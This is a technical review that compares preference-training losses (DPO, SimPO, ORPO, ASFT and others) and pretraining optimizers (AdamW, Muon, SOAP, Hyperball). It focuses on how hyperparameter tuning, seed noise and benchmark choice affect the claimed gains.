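Two other methods from 2024, ORPO and ASFT, use odds. Let p(y) = exp(L(y)), a kind of average probability per token, and odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)). Then

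ORPO loss = −log p(w) − λ × log σ( log odds(w) − log odds(l) )

ASFT loss = −log p(w) − λ × [ log σ(log odds(w)) + log σ(−log odds(l)) ]

The first term in each loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer. Both methods can therefore start from a pretrained model and combine supervised fine-tuning with preference training in one stage, with λ setting the weight of the preference part. ORPO compares the two answers with each other, while ASFT scores each one separately, raising the odds of the preferred answer and lowering those of the rejected one.

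| Published method | Score for an answer | Compares answers | Separate SFT stage | Scaling parameter β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Change from reference model | In pairs | Yes | Yes |
| SimPO | Average log-probability | In pairs | Yes | Yes, plus γ |
| ORPO | Odds | In pairs | No | No |
| ASFT | Odds | Singly | No | No |

If ORPO as published performs worse than DPO, the cause could be the odds ratio, the missing SFT stage, the extra SFT term or the missing β. SimPO and DPO share a pipeline, but SimPO drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over response length and adds a margin. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that developers could add the averaging and the margin to other losses, and that SimPO benefits from an extra hyperparameter.

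### SimPO's original lead

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO from four starting models. The table gives win rates in percent on two benchmarks, both judged by another language model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical prompts, and its win rate is not corrected for length.

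| Starting model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO led all eight comparisons. A lucky seed probably doesn't explain this, because the luck would have had to recur with each starting model. Unequal tuning could explain it, because the same inequality can recur across models. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers might not have tuned their baselines enough, and they searched four learning rates for every method. But they tried only three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), against two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. Including the learning rates, that makes 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for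 SimPO.

The SimPO paper's range of β for DPO may also have been too high. In later experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below that range. Their Llama experiment used the same two training datasets as the third row of the table, but SimPO's lead was 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 3.8, and 2.5 points on Arena-Hard instead of 7.5. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different training details, so the change can't all be attributed to the wider search for β.

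### Splitting ORPO and ASFT into two stages

Before comparing all the losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO and ASFT need to be one-stage methods. The preference part of each loss already raises the probability of the preferred answer. In ASFT, it contains exactly the same −log p(w) as the SFT term, because σ(log odds(w)) equals p(w). They therefore suspected that the SFT term was redundant and that a separate SFT stage would work better.

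They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. They also used its preferred answers for the SFT stage so that it added no new data. The one-stage versions could train for two epochs (passes through the data) to keep the training budgets similar.

| Starting model and loss | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
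| Pretrained model, published loss | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT model, published loss | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT model, loss without SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

DPO scored 23.4 and 17.5 from the same SFT model. As published, ORPO trails DPO by almost nine points on AlpacaEval 2. The extra stage doesn't help by itself (middle row), but removing the SFT term as well brings ORPO level with DPO. The middle row may understate how well the published losses perform in two stages, because the search covered learning rates only up to 10^−6 for models that started from SFT, while the one-stage versions used rates at least six times higher.

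In a separate experiment, every method did worse when preference training started from the raw pretrained model instead of a model with full SFT. However, using only 5% to 10% of the available SFT examples gave at least 95% of the final score.

The next change was to multiply the log odds by β:

ORPO with β = −log σ( β × log odds(w) − β × log odds(l) )

ASFT with β = −log σ( β × log odds(w) ) − log σ( −β × log odds(l) )

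Setting β to 1 gives the original preference terms. Tuning β instead raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. When a 3B model summarized Reddit posts, tuning raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. A search that includes β = 1 can't lower the best score, and picking the best of six runs tends to raise it by chance, but normally by far less than 43 points.

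Someone who likes ORPO because it needs only one stage could fairly object that the two-stage version is no longer ORPO. ORPO as published did worse than DPO in this test, and a developer choosing between the two methods should know that. The two-stage result shows only that the odds-based loss was not the cause.

### Eight losses after tuning

The main comparison added the variants IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the Reddit task, and Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on general instructions. For general instructions, they used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training.

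These are the results for the 8B model. The last column averages the AlpacaEval 2 scores of each method's three best configurations.

| Loss | Compares answers | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO with β | In pairs | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 | 25.7 |
| IPO | In pairs | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | In pairs | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
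| DPO | In pairs | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 26.2 |
| NCA | Singly | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Singly | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | Singly | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| ASFT with β | Singly | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 | 20.3 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. This is a fair reading of the length-controlled scores, where ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points with a standard error of about 1.0 from evaluation noise alone, if the two scores' errors are independent. ORPO's raw-score lead of 4.9 points, with a standard error of 1.8, is harder to dismiss, although judges' preference for long answers can inflate a raw win rate.

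ORPO's first place also depends on one good configuration. When each method is scored by the average of its top three configurations, ORPO falls behind the other three losses that compare answers in pairs. The headline figures are each method's best AlpacaEval 2 score from its search, so the same benchmark was used to choose the settings and measure the result. This favours methods whose scores vary a lot between configurations and methods with more configurations in their search.

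The hyperparameter searches were not quite equal either. DPO and IPO were tried at three learning rates, since performance had fallen steadily as the rate decreased. SimPO was tried at only one on the 8B model, with γ fixed at half of β. It still beat DPO slightly, so a fuller search might have restored part of its original lead.

### What the error bars measure

Gorbatovski and colleagues give a standard deviation for every AlpacaEval 2 score, such as 0.8 points for DPO. They trained each configuration once, so these figures can only reflect evaluation noise. They also report standard deviations over four seeds for a further set of mathematics tests. These seeds appear to change only the random sampling of answers rather than repeat the training, because even the pretrained model with no further training has a standard deviation (0.24 points for the 7B model).

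The table can therefore support claims about which of these eight models are better, but without a measure of training noise, it can't rank DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO as methods or show that they are equal.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 DPO variants on a 1.5B model with five seeds each, which gives an idea of how large that noise can be. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the reported spread between runs was 0.6 points for DPO and 1.8 for SimPO. If those are standard deviations, two runs of the same method would have to differ by more than 1.7 points for DPO, or 4.9 for SimPO, to exceed seed noise at the 5% level. These figures may not carry over to a larger model and a different benchmark, but the four leading losses in the table above are only 1.4 points apart.

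Running more seeds would have been feasible. Each training run took at most six hours on eight GPUs, so four extra runs for the best configuration of each of the eight losses would have taken at most 64 GPU-days, about a tenth of the 651 the project used.

### Comparing in pairs or scoring singly

The clearest difference is between the four losses that compare answers in pairs and the four that score answers singly. On the 8B model, the pairwise losses averaged 27.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and the others averaged 22.6. Each pairwise loss beat all four of the others in every column of the table. If the grouping made no difference, any four of the eight losses would be equally likely to take the top four places. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, so the probability of this result is 1/70, or 0.014.

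This test is better evidence about methods than the individual error bars, because each of the eight scores comes from a separate training run and includes that run's noise. It would be weaker evidence if the researchers had first noticed the grouping in these results. But the pattern recurred on mathematics with a different model, Qwen 2.5 14B, where the pairwise losses averaged 32.3% and the others 30.8%, again with no overlap between the two groups' scores.

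An invented example shows why the distinction could matter. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between them and gives −log σ(2) = 0.13. A single-answer loss scores each separately and gives −log σ(3) − log σ(−1) = 1.36. If both scores drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the ranking and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the single-answer loss falls to 0.63. The single-answer loss therefore rewards the model for correcting the general level of its scores on each prompt, even when that doesn't improve the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity the model needs to tell good answers from bad ones.

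They tested the idea on tiny networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers, and here they did repeat the training, 1,000 times per setting. Without a built-in bias towards some prompts, the networks ranked equally well whichever loss they were trained with. With the bias, pairwise losses gave better results in networks with three hidden units. The smallest networks showed no clear gap between losses, and those with more than four units had enough capacity to do well with any loss.

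The language models show a similar pattern. On the easy Reddit task, models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, and the model trained with ASFT won 87%. On general instructions, the 3B model scored between 10% and 11.5% with every loss. Only the 8B model showed a clear gap between losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues interpret this to mean that the task was of intermediate difficulty for that model's capacity. Their interpretation fits the results, but it doesn't let us predict whether a new task will be of intermediate difficulty for a given model.

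The cleanest tests switch from single answers to pairs and keep the score for an answer the same. On the 14B model, this switch raised mathematics accuracy from 29.2% to 31.6% with the score from a method called AlphaPO, and from 27.5% to 28.4% with the score from one called forward KL. These results support the claim that pairing helps, but forward KL in pairs still did worse than all four single-answer losses from the main comparison. Pairing mattered more than the choice between DPO's score and the odds, but a poor score can lower accuracy by more than pairing raises it.

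### Later evidence on SimPO

SimPO has kept its reputation despite these results. In a January 2026 survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi take its superiority as given and ask, "Why does SimPO outperform DPO despite apparent simplicity?" *ξ-DPO* (2026) starts from SimPO, argues that its hyperparameters β and γ are hard to set, and proposes another loss with only one hyperparameter, reporting that this loss, too, gives superior results.

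In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, however, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that DPO scored higher than SimPO. They trained an 8B model on the same preference data with each loss, trying 32 combinations of settings for SimPO. The average over 11 benchmarks was 63.4 with DPO and 62.4 with SimPO, up from 57.2 before preference training.

Most of that one-point gap comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. Without that benchmark, DPO averages 66.1 and SimPO 65.8. Much of the original evidence for SimPO came from AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark where it lost most heavily here. Geng and colleagues ran the experiment as a side test of whether the data would also work with SimPO, and they had picked that dataset because it gave the best results with DPO. The result is fair evidence against a large, general advantage for SimPO, but weak evidence that DPO is better.

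*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found an even less stable order. SimPO came last of the 20 variants, and on GSM8K it scored 38.7 to DPO's 49.1. On another task it was slightly ahead of DPO, 26.7 to 26.5. Overall, the study estimated the effect of changing the loss at about one point, compared with about 50 for model size. With five seeds per variant and a strict significance threshold (p < 0.0026, to allow for many comparisons), it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, even at DPO's lower noise level, so it could easily have missed one-point improvements.

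### Data, and the comparison with PPO

In the same work, Geng and colleagues show how much the data can matter when the loss stays fixed. They always used DPO and started from the same model, but generated the answers with different pairs of small models, treating the larger model's answer as preferred. The average score ranged from 59.3 with the weakest pair to 63.4 with the best, a gap four times the difference between DPO and SimPO. In a wider test of 21 datasets, scores rose with the difference in quality between preferred and rejected answers, up to a difference of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Two datasets made the model worse even though both answers came from much stronger models.

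Ivison and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts separately. Better data produced the largest gains, up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. Replacing DPO with PPO improved results by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks.

Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a more consistent advantage for PPO, which beat DPO in all their tests, including difficult programming contests. To do this, PPO needed large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the trained one. Earlier comparisons that favoured DPO may have used a weaker version of PPO, much as PPO had once beaten a TRPO baseline that lacked PPO's code additions.

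Even a well-tuned comparison of PPO and DPO changes more than the loss. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO generates new ones during training and gets a reward for each. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that methods limited to fixed data need that data to cover a much wider range of possible answers. PPO's advantage may therefore come from its fresh data, which one could test by giving DPO newly generated pairs during training.

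## Optimizers for language-model pretraining: claimed speedups and tuned baselines

Pretraining, the stage before preference training, teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It made up more than 95% of the cost of training DeepSeek V3, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026). An optimizer that reached the same quality with half the tokens would save almost half the cost. Several papers have claimed gains of that size over AdamW, the usual choice. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals, the largest speedup over it was 1.4-fold, falling to about 1.1-fold for their biggest models.

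### How AdamW and Muon change the weights

The loss in pretraining measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. The optimizer turns the gradients into an update. AdamW does this separately for each weight w:

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

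η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the step sizes of different weights more similar. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, m/√v is about 1 for both, and both move by about η. The last term is weight decay, which pulls each weight toward zero. With η at 0.001 and the decay strength λ at 0.1, it removes 0.01% of the weight at every step.

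Muon treats all the weights that connect two layers as one matrix. Like AdamW, it keeps a running average of gradients, but it then evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's independent directions. If the averaged gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon applies an update with a strength of about 1 in both. This takes several extra matrix multiplications per step. Muon handles only the matrices in the hidden layers, and AdamW usually updates everything else. The optimizers SOAP and Kron also work on whole matrices.

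Papers usually summarize the benefit of a new optimizer as a speedup:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

If Muon reaches some loss after 20 billion tokens and AdamW would need 28 billion, the speedup is 1.4. Wen and colleagues estimate the AdamW figure from a curve fitted to its losses at several amounts of data. At a fixed loss, a weak baseline inflates the ratio by multiplication:

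claimed speedup = speedup over tuned AdamW × speedup from tuning AdamW

So if tuning alone makes AdamW twice as fast, a claimed twofold speedup over the untuned version is no gain at all.

Small errors in the loss also become large errors in the speedup. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that the loss can fall as slowly as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% more or less compute, since a small relative change in loss is divided by 0.05 to get the equivalent change in compute.

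### Eleven optimizers, tuned separately

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They measured the amount of training data in multiples of the "Chinchilla" ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an earlier study had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Their models trained on one, two, four or eight times that amount. Tuning had three phases:

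1. For six combinations of model size and data, they started from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. This is called coordinate descent.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or data, and tuned only those for six more combinations. AdamW had four of these, while Muon had only the learning rate.
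3. They fitted a formula to the best values from all twelve combinations and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

In one of the AdamW searches, a longer warmup (the period in which the learning rate rises from zero) and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, this 1.1% reduction is equivalent to roughly 21% of the compute.

Many earlier papers had a much larger flaw in their AdamW baseline, whose settings they took from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed the same twofold speedup for many of the rival optimizers.

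Optimizers work best at different settings, so giving two of them the same settings does not make a comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that saves memory by keeping only one running average. A comparison with a shared value of 0.1 would favour AdamW.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much shared settings can distort a comparison. Muon-SW modifies Muon by reducing weight decay as the learning rate falls. Its speedup over ordinary Muon was 1.52 when both used the same settings, but 1.03 after Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay jointly for each method. The shared product of learning rate and weight decay was far too high for both methods. The best product was about a fifth of that value for ordinary Muon and about a quarter for Muon-SW. Muon-SW applies only 73% as much decay over a whole run,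 so it partly corrected the excess, and this correction inflated its measured speedup. At the tuned settings, Muon-SW still did better on all four matched seeds, so a small real advantage remained.

In Wen and colleagues' tuned comparison, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones all worked on whole matrices and were typically about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters. Muon led with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, and their lower loss no longer produced better benchmark results. With the most data, AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98.

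The ranking of optimizers can also change during training. Their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end, so the optimizer with the lowest loss at the halfway point may not have the lowest loss when training finishes. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only models that have completed their planned training.

Their own search has two weaknesses. The first is that coordinate descent can miss the best combination when two hyperparameters depend on each other. Xin notes that good pairs of learning rate and weight decay lie along a narrow diagonal, so changing either one alone can make the loss worse even when changing both would help. The second is that they checked the predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, where the loss was within 0.003 of the best they could find. Muon had no such check, so a poor learning rate could explain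 part of the drop in its speedup to 1.1.

### Why another benchmark had different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned each optimizer, training about 2,900 models in total. Yet the optimizers that performed best in their tests were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which is designed to reduce noise in the gradients.

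| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million |
| Tokens per batch, smallest models | At least 400,000 | 16,000 to 262,000 |
| Learning rates, larger models | 0.004 to 0.008 (520 million) | 0.001 to 0.002 (720 million) |
| Best optimizers | Muon, SOAP, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |

Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Each optimizer step uses gradients averaged over a batch, so smaller batches give noisier gradients. They argue that AdEMAMix and MARS have an advantage with small batches because these optimizers are good at averaging out noise, and that this advantage disappears with larger batches.

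This doesn't fit Semenov and colleagues' results well. MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. AdEMAMix and MARS led by a wide margin with batches of a million tokens, close to Wen and colleagues' range. Wen and colleagues found MARS slower than Muon but did not test AdEMAMix, so the two studies don't conflict on that optimizer.

Their second explanation, tuning, has better support. Semenov and colleagues tuned on short runs of small models and carried many of the settings over to longer runs and larger models. When they checked the learning rate on a longer run, SOAP and their version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value they tried, so the best value may have been higher, as Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon separate learning rates for its matrices and for the weights that AdamW updates. Rerunning the 720-million-parameter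 comparison with higher learning rates would test this explanation directly.

The same optimizer name can refer to two methods. The original Muon applied no weight decay to the matrices it updates, while a later version, which Semenov and colleagues call D-Muon, does. D-Muon did much better at every model size where they compared the two. In another experiment, on a 583-million-parameter model, they changed the weight decay, the final learning rate and an extra loss term from the values used in an earlier SOAP paper. These changes reversed the ranking of SOAP and AdamW.

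### The best of n settings

How much tuning is fair depends on how much the eventual user can afford. The expected best score from *Show Your Work* takes this into account. The best of n random trials scores at most v with probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the share of settings that score at most v. Subtracting F(v−)ⁿ, where F(v−) is the share that score strictly less, leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v, so

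expected best score = sum over all v of v × ( F(v)ⁿ − F(v−)ⁿ )

For a loss, the best trial is the lowest, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose optimizer A reaches a loss of 3.10 with half of its possible settings and 3.20 with the other half. Optimizer B reaches 3.00 with one setting in ten and 3.30 with the rest. A search misses all the good settings with probability 0.5ⁿ for A and 0.9ⁿ for B:

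expected best loss of A = 3.10 + 0.10 × 0.5ⁿ

expected best loss of B = 3.00 + 0.30 × 0.9ⁿ

| Settings tried | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.150 | 3.270 |
| 5 | 3.103 | 3.177 |
| 10 | 3.100 | 3.105 |
| 11 | 3.100 | 3.094 |
| 20 | 3.100 | 3.036 |

A is the better choice for a team that can try up to ten settings, and B for a team that can try more. A paper that reports only each optimizer's best result after 20 trials would be correct about B's potential but would mislead a team that can run only five.

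*Show Your Work* found such reversals in practice. On the task of sorting film reviews into five grades, logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional network when each was given fewer than ten trials, but lower expected accuracy when each was given more. In a comparison of three ways to feed word representations into a classifier, simple word vectors were best with less than two hours of computing, a pretrained language model with fixed weights was best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model was best with ten days.

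These curves become unreliable when n is close to the number of trials the team ran. In one simulation by Tang and colleagues, each method had 25 trials, and the original estimator ranked the wrong method first for every budget from 20 to 25. Bootstrapped intervals have a similar problem. With 50 trials, the nominal 95% interval for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

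In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW under data, time and tuning budgets. They trained two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and two image classifiers. For each optimizer and task, they tried 23 settings with one seed, then trained the best setting with five matched seeds.

With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, reducing it by 4.8% and 7.0% on the language models and by 11.5% and 26.0% on the image classifiers. If the two optimizers were equal, one of them would have the lower loss in all 20 pairs only about twice in a million experiments. The result covers these four tasks and the chosen settings, since the team did not repeat the search with other seeds.

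With equal training time, AdamW had a lower validation loss than Muon on both language models, by 7.0% and 3.4% when averaged over the course of training. The optimizer took 56% to 70% of training time with Muon, partly because of its extra matrix calculations, and 6% to 9% with AdamW. These figures come from a basic implementation on a single GPU. Wen and colleagues cite work that kept Muon's overhead below 10%, so the reversal is weak evidence about large training runs.

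Akhtar and colleagues calculated the expected drop in performance if a team's tuning budget let it try only some of the 23 settings. The table gives this drop relative to the best setting for the same optimizer, averaged over the tasks.

| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Since each column uses its own optimizer's best setting as the reference, the table alone does not show which optimizer is better. A rough calculation combines it with Muon's lead after tuning. On the smaller language model, Muon's average loss during training was 3.25% lower than AdamW's. With one random setting each, and AdamW's best result set to 1, the expected results are

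AdamW: 1 × 1.0752 = 1.075

Muon: 0.9675 × 1.1366 = 1.100

AdamW would be about 2% ahead. With five settings each, the results would be 1.004 and 0.984, and Muon would lead by 2%. The exact figures are uncertain because the calculation applies an average over four tasks to one of them. They also depend on which 23 settings the team chose, since a narrower range around good values would have lowered the penalty for trying only one. AlgoPerf, a contest for training methods, includes the tuning budget in its rules.

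### When large runs cannot be repeated

Nobody is likely to train a model with tens of billions of parameters five times with each optimizer, let alone repeat the search for good settings. Requiring repeated runs would therefore seem to rule out any claim about optimizers at the scale where they matter most.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report some of the largest comparisons. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and models with up to 72 billion that use only part of their weights for each token, on up to 3 trillion tokens. SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW and stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. The team set the learning rates so that the typical update size matched across optimizers, but different optimizers may work best with updates of different sizes.

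Developers have used Muon to train large models, including Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 (*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, 2026). This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how well AdamW would have done on the same models.

The lack of repeated seeds may be less serious for pretraining loss than for reinforcement learning. In Xin's smallest models, the noise between seeds was about 0.001 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The gap between the two versions of Muon was 0.035 at the shared setting and 0.003 after tuning, so the choice of settings changed the gap by about 30 times the seed noise. If large models behave similarly, a single run of each optimizer could be enough to detect a moderate difference, provided both are well tuned.

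A series of smaller models can also replace some of the missing repetition. Suppose a team trains once at each of Wen and colleagues' four model sizes, and each measured speedup has the same standard deviation σ. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of model size has a standard error of

σ × √( 1/4 + (x − x̄)² / S )

Here x is the logarithm of the size of interest, x̄ is the average logarithm of the four sizes, and S is the sum of the squared distances of those four logarithms from x̄. In the middle of the range, the standard error is σ/2, the same as for the average of four runs at one size. At 1.2 billion parameters it is 0.85σ. At 7 billion it is 1.8σ, so the prediction is noisier than a single measurement at that size. The calculation also assumes that the trend stays straight outside the range.

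*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fits a curve of loss against compute to the best runs for each optimizer, then resamples those runs to get an interval for the speedup. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the target loss, with an interval from 1.49 to 1.63. The curves had nearly the same slope, about 0.05, so this speedup corresponds to a difference in loss of only 2.2%. The interval covers the scatter of the runs around the curve. It would not reveal whether all the AdamW runs were slightly mistuned, because that would shift the whole curve.

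Tuning that gets worse as models grow is a more serious problem. Qiu and colleagues tested rules for adjusting hyperparameters to model size. They scaled the learning rate with µP, a rule designed so that the value that works best on a narrow network also works on a wide one, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under standard scaling, the speedups quickly vanished as the models grew.

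The same optimizers can therefore show a steady gain or a shrinking one, depending on how the researcher scales their settings. This could plausibly explain some of the drop to 1.1 in Wen and colleagues' experiment, whose largest models used predicted settings. It can't explain all of it, because the speedups had already declined somewhat among the smaller models, which Wen and colleagues tuned directly. The two studies also used different data and tuned AdamW differently. In both, Muon beats a tuned AdamW at these sizes, but it remains unclear whether the speedup at a little over a billion parameters is closer to 1.1 or 1.4.

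Xin found the best settings for models with 1.9 and 3.9 million active parameters and used them to predict the best settings for a model with 15 million. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Compared with tuning directly, they raised the loss by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for Muon-SW. Because both losses rose, the gap between the methods shrank only from 0.0051 to 0.0045. If Xin had tuned one method directly and used predicted settings for the other, the error would have been up to 40% of the gap.

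The tuned gap in that study also grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051, and Xin concludes that Muon-SW has a larger advantage in larger models. The evidence for this is weak because the increase is about twice the seed noise in a single measured gap, the two larger sizes had one seed each, and some of the best settings at those sizes lay outside the range Xin tried.

Wen and colleagues extrapolated further, predicting from 16 runs that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter. Khona and colleagues found that Muon did better than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but they trained on at least a trillion tokens, or 125 per parameter, and often used much larger batches. Since Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers gain more when data is plentiful, Khona and colleagues' result doesn't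 refute the prediction. But it makes the prediction a poor guide for developers, who usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### A larger gain from Hyperball

If Muon's gain shrank because weight decay scaled poorly, replacing weight decay might restore it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tests one replacement, Hyperball. Weight decay controls the size of the weights indirectly, by shrinking them a little at each step. Hyperball keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value and also fixes the size of each update, so the learning rate directly controls how far the matrix turns at each step.

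At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with weight decay was again only about 10% faster than AdamW. Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster, and the gain grew with longer training. Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to carry over to other model sizes. The best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay.

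This changes what we can conclude about Muon from the earlier decline. The measured speedup came from a combination of Muon, weight decay and a rule for choosing their settings, and replacing one component doubled or tripled the gain. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, a weakness that the first *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* paper criticized.

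### Fine-tuning after Muon

Developers want a model that is good after fine-tuning, and pretraining loss is only a proxy for that. Two studies from autumn 2026 reach different conclusions about whether Muon's advantage remains after fine-tuning.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 to 600 million parameters. They measured each fine-tuned model's loss on the new task and on the original kind of text; the second loss shows how much the model has forgotten. Muon always had the lower loss before fine-tuning. With little pretraining data, it also gave the better combination of learning and forgetting afterwards, but with enough data AdamW overtook it. When they fine-tuned on a collection of mathematics questions, AdamW moved ahead at 320 pretraining tokens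 per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of the clear AdamW advantage expected from that trend. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, they pretrained models of that size on 24 or 193 billion tokens, about 20 or 160 per parameter, and fine-tuned them on a broad set of instructions. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks.

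| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | 24 billion tokens | 193 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | AdamW | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW | Muon | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Muon | AdamW | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Muon | Muon | 18.8 | 27.6 |

The models pretrained with Muon scored higher whichever optimizer Zhao and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and the lead was larger with more data. The differences look large next to the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, but those come from three seeds that cover only fine-tuning. For each amount of data, all the scores for an optimizer seem to come from one pretrained model, so a reader can't separate the effect of Muon from the luck of one pretraining run. Luck is a less likely explanation at the smaller amount of data, because models trained with a mix of Muon and AdamW steps also did better on average there than those trained with AdamW alone.

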